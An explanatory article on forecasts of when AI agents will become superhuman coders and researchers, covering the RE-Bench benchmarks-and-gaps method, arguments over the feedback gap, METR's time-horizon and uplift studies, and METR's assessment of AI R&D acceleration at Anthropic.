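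The forecast's "benchmarks and gaps" method first estimates when agents will saturate RE-Bench, then adds the time they will need to gain the abilities that RE-Bench doesn't test. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could reach with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores for agents with a 16-hour budget, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026.

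They didn't expect agents at that level to replace anyone. They expected the agents to still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and AI algorithms to progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024.

The table gives the median estimates for the remaining gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
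|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised work inside AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps between them can be added together. The median gaps total about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These totals are a rough guide, because the estimates are very uncertain and, in the model, better AI speeds up progress along the way. The model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for factors outside the model moved these dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

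FutureSearch roughly agreed with the other forecasters about when agents would saturate RE-Bench, and expected agents to master month-long tasks slightly sooner than the others did. Its later date comes from the other gaps, especially the lack of feedback.

### How much does feedback matter?

Most RE-Bench tasks give the agent a running score. To cross the feedback gap, an agent would have to complete a month-long project without one, with no tests to run and only a vague description of what to deliver.

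Lifland first estimated the effect of removing best-of-k and the running score at 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because many real tasks are much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench without its scorer. He then cut the result by 50% to 90%, because a model that can already handle huge coding projects must have learned to cope with poor feedback. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6.

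Jurkovic guessed that best-of-k is worth four to eight months of progress and accounts for about a third of the gap, implying a total gap of 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected skill at very long tasks to close about half of that gap, and thought that training on tasks with clear answers might carry over to other work. The final median of three months still looks low. In METR's data, models' best success rate on messy tasks longer than an hour matched the rate they had reached on cleaner tasks seven months earlier. The lag was 15 months for shorter tasks.

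Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, calls the lack of feedback "our biggest crux". Models learn from human ratings or automatic tests, and both are hard to provide for long projects. Schwarz argues that if a software project takes a person six months, developers can hardly spend much less time training an AI to do it, because they may need that long to produce examples or check the results.

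This argument is strongest if models need direct practice on six-month projects. Developers might avoid much of the delay by training on projects that people have already finished, or by relying on skills learned from shorter tasks. In 2025 nobody had good evidence on how well such skills carry over to longer projects, which is why careful forecasters could differ by a factor of six.

### Criticism and revisions

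The main criticism of the model is that RE-Bench has little influence on its result. The curve predicts saturation in 2026, but the forecasters put their own dates into the simulation. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The curve also depends on an assumed maximum score of around 2.0. With a maximum below 1.5, agents would never reach saturation. The gap estimates are mostly judgments about systems that didn't exist yet, so nobody could test them against past results.

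Another objection concerns time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a path on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all the doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even if it starts at one second. This is a serious problem for a forecast based on time horizons alone. It matters less for the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, where the horizon only has to reach about a month before the forecast depends on the other gaps instead.

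In May 2025 Lifland treated the 10% figure as uncertain and changed how the model handles diminishing returns to research. These and other changes moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. A year later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier, using a slightly different milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

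The forecast that agents would saturate RE-Bench in 2026 looks reasonable so far. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 1.13 by November 2025, though on a partly different set of tasks. Opus 4.6's 97% pass rate doesn't show whether agents have saturated the benchmark, because the pass mark is well below 1.5.

### Judgment and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, is directly relevant to the feedback dispute. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

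In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support FutureSearch's view that skill at checkable work doesn't automatically bring good judgment. But they come from only a few kinds of task, and designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too.

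In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is far larger than most forecasters think. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their internal work. Naam extends METR's results with a broader index of AI capabilities and estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes).

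This difference arises partly because the best models overall were ahead of the ones in the companies' data. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Much of the remaining difference may come from whose working time defines a task's length. METR usually times people who are new to the code. When METR gave such people real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own employees would need, the same job would count as much shorter in their data, and a 33-fold difference would shrink to roughly 2-fold to 7-fold.

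Naam also responds to the objections that the capabilities index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal when the required success rate is 80%. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%.

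Naam's comparison is still useful because it covers work that companies wanted done. It gives good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to take over 12 hours of an employee's work. Its exact ratios are much less reliable than that general conclusion.

### How much faster do researchers work?

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds people up. METR's earlier trials compared developers working with and without AI. The first, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second trial gave unreliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably left out some of the people whom AI helped most. It was also hard to record how long each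 task took when developers ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task similar to RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

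Opus 4.6 already passes nearly all its RE-Bench runs, so a pass rate could hardly show that a newer model was better. Measuring people's time revealed a large difference between the two models. The benefit over working without AI could be even larger.

The pilot doesn't show that Fable 5 makes AI research 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 does, because it used only one task, and an unusually favourable one. Anyone can time a script and see at once whether a change helped. If work like this took up half of a researcher's time and the other half didn't change, the overall speed-up would be about 1.3 times. Experiments also have to wait for computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

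### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason.

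According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

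METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplies it by roughly 1.7. This is more than many people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The speed-up is also larger than Lifland and Jurkovic predicted for when RE-Bench is saturated. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, as they assumed, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and their upper figure was 1.6.

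Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so it is hard to assess METR's finding that nothing obvious will stop further acceleration over the next year.

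Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

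The assessment led the AI 2027 forecasters to shorten their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the original scenario. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

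That is a large change to base on one company's data, much of it secret. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, so its result doesn't show that models have crossed the feedback gap. Anthropic could have doubled its pace with agents doing more and more of the engineering while its staff still chose the research questions and judged the results. FutureSearch's objection applies to the next step, when agents would also have to choose the questions and judge the results.
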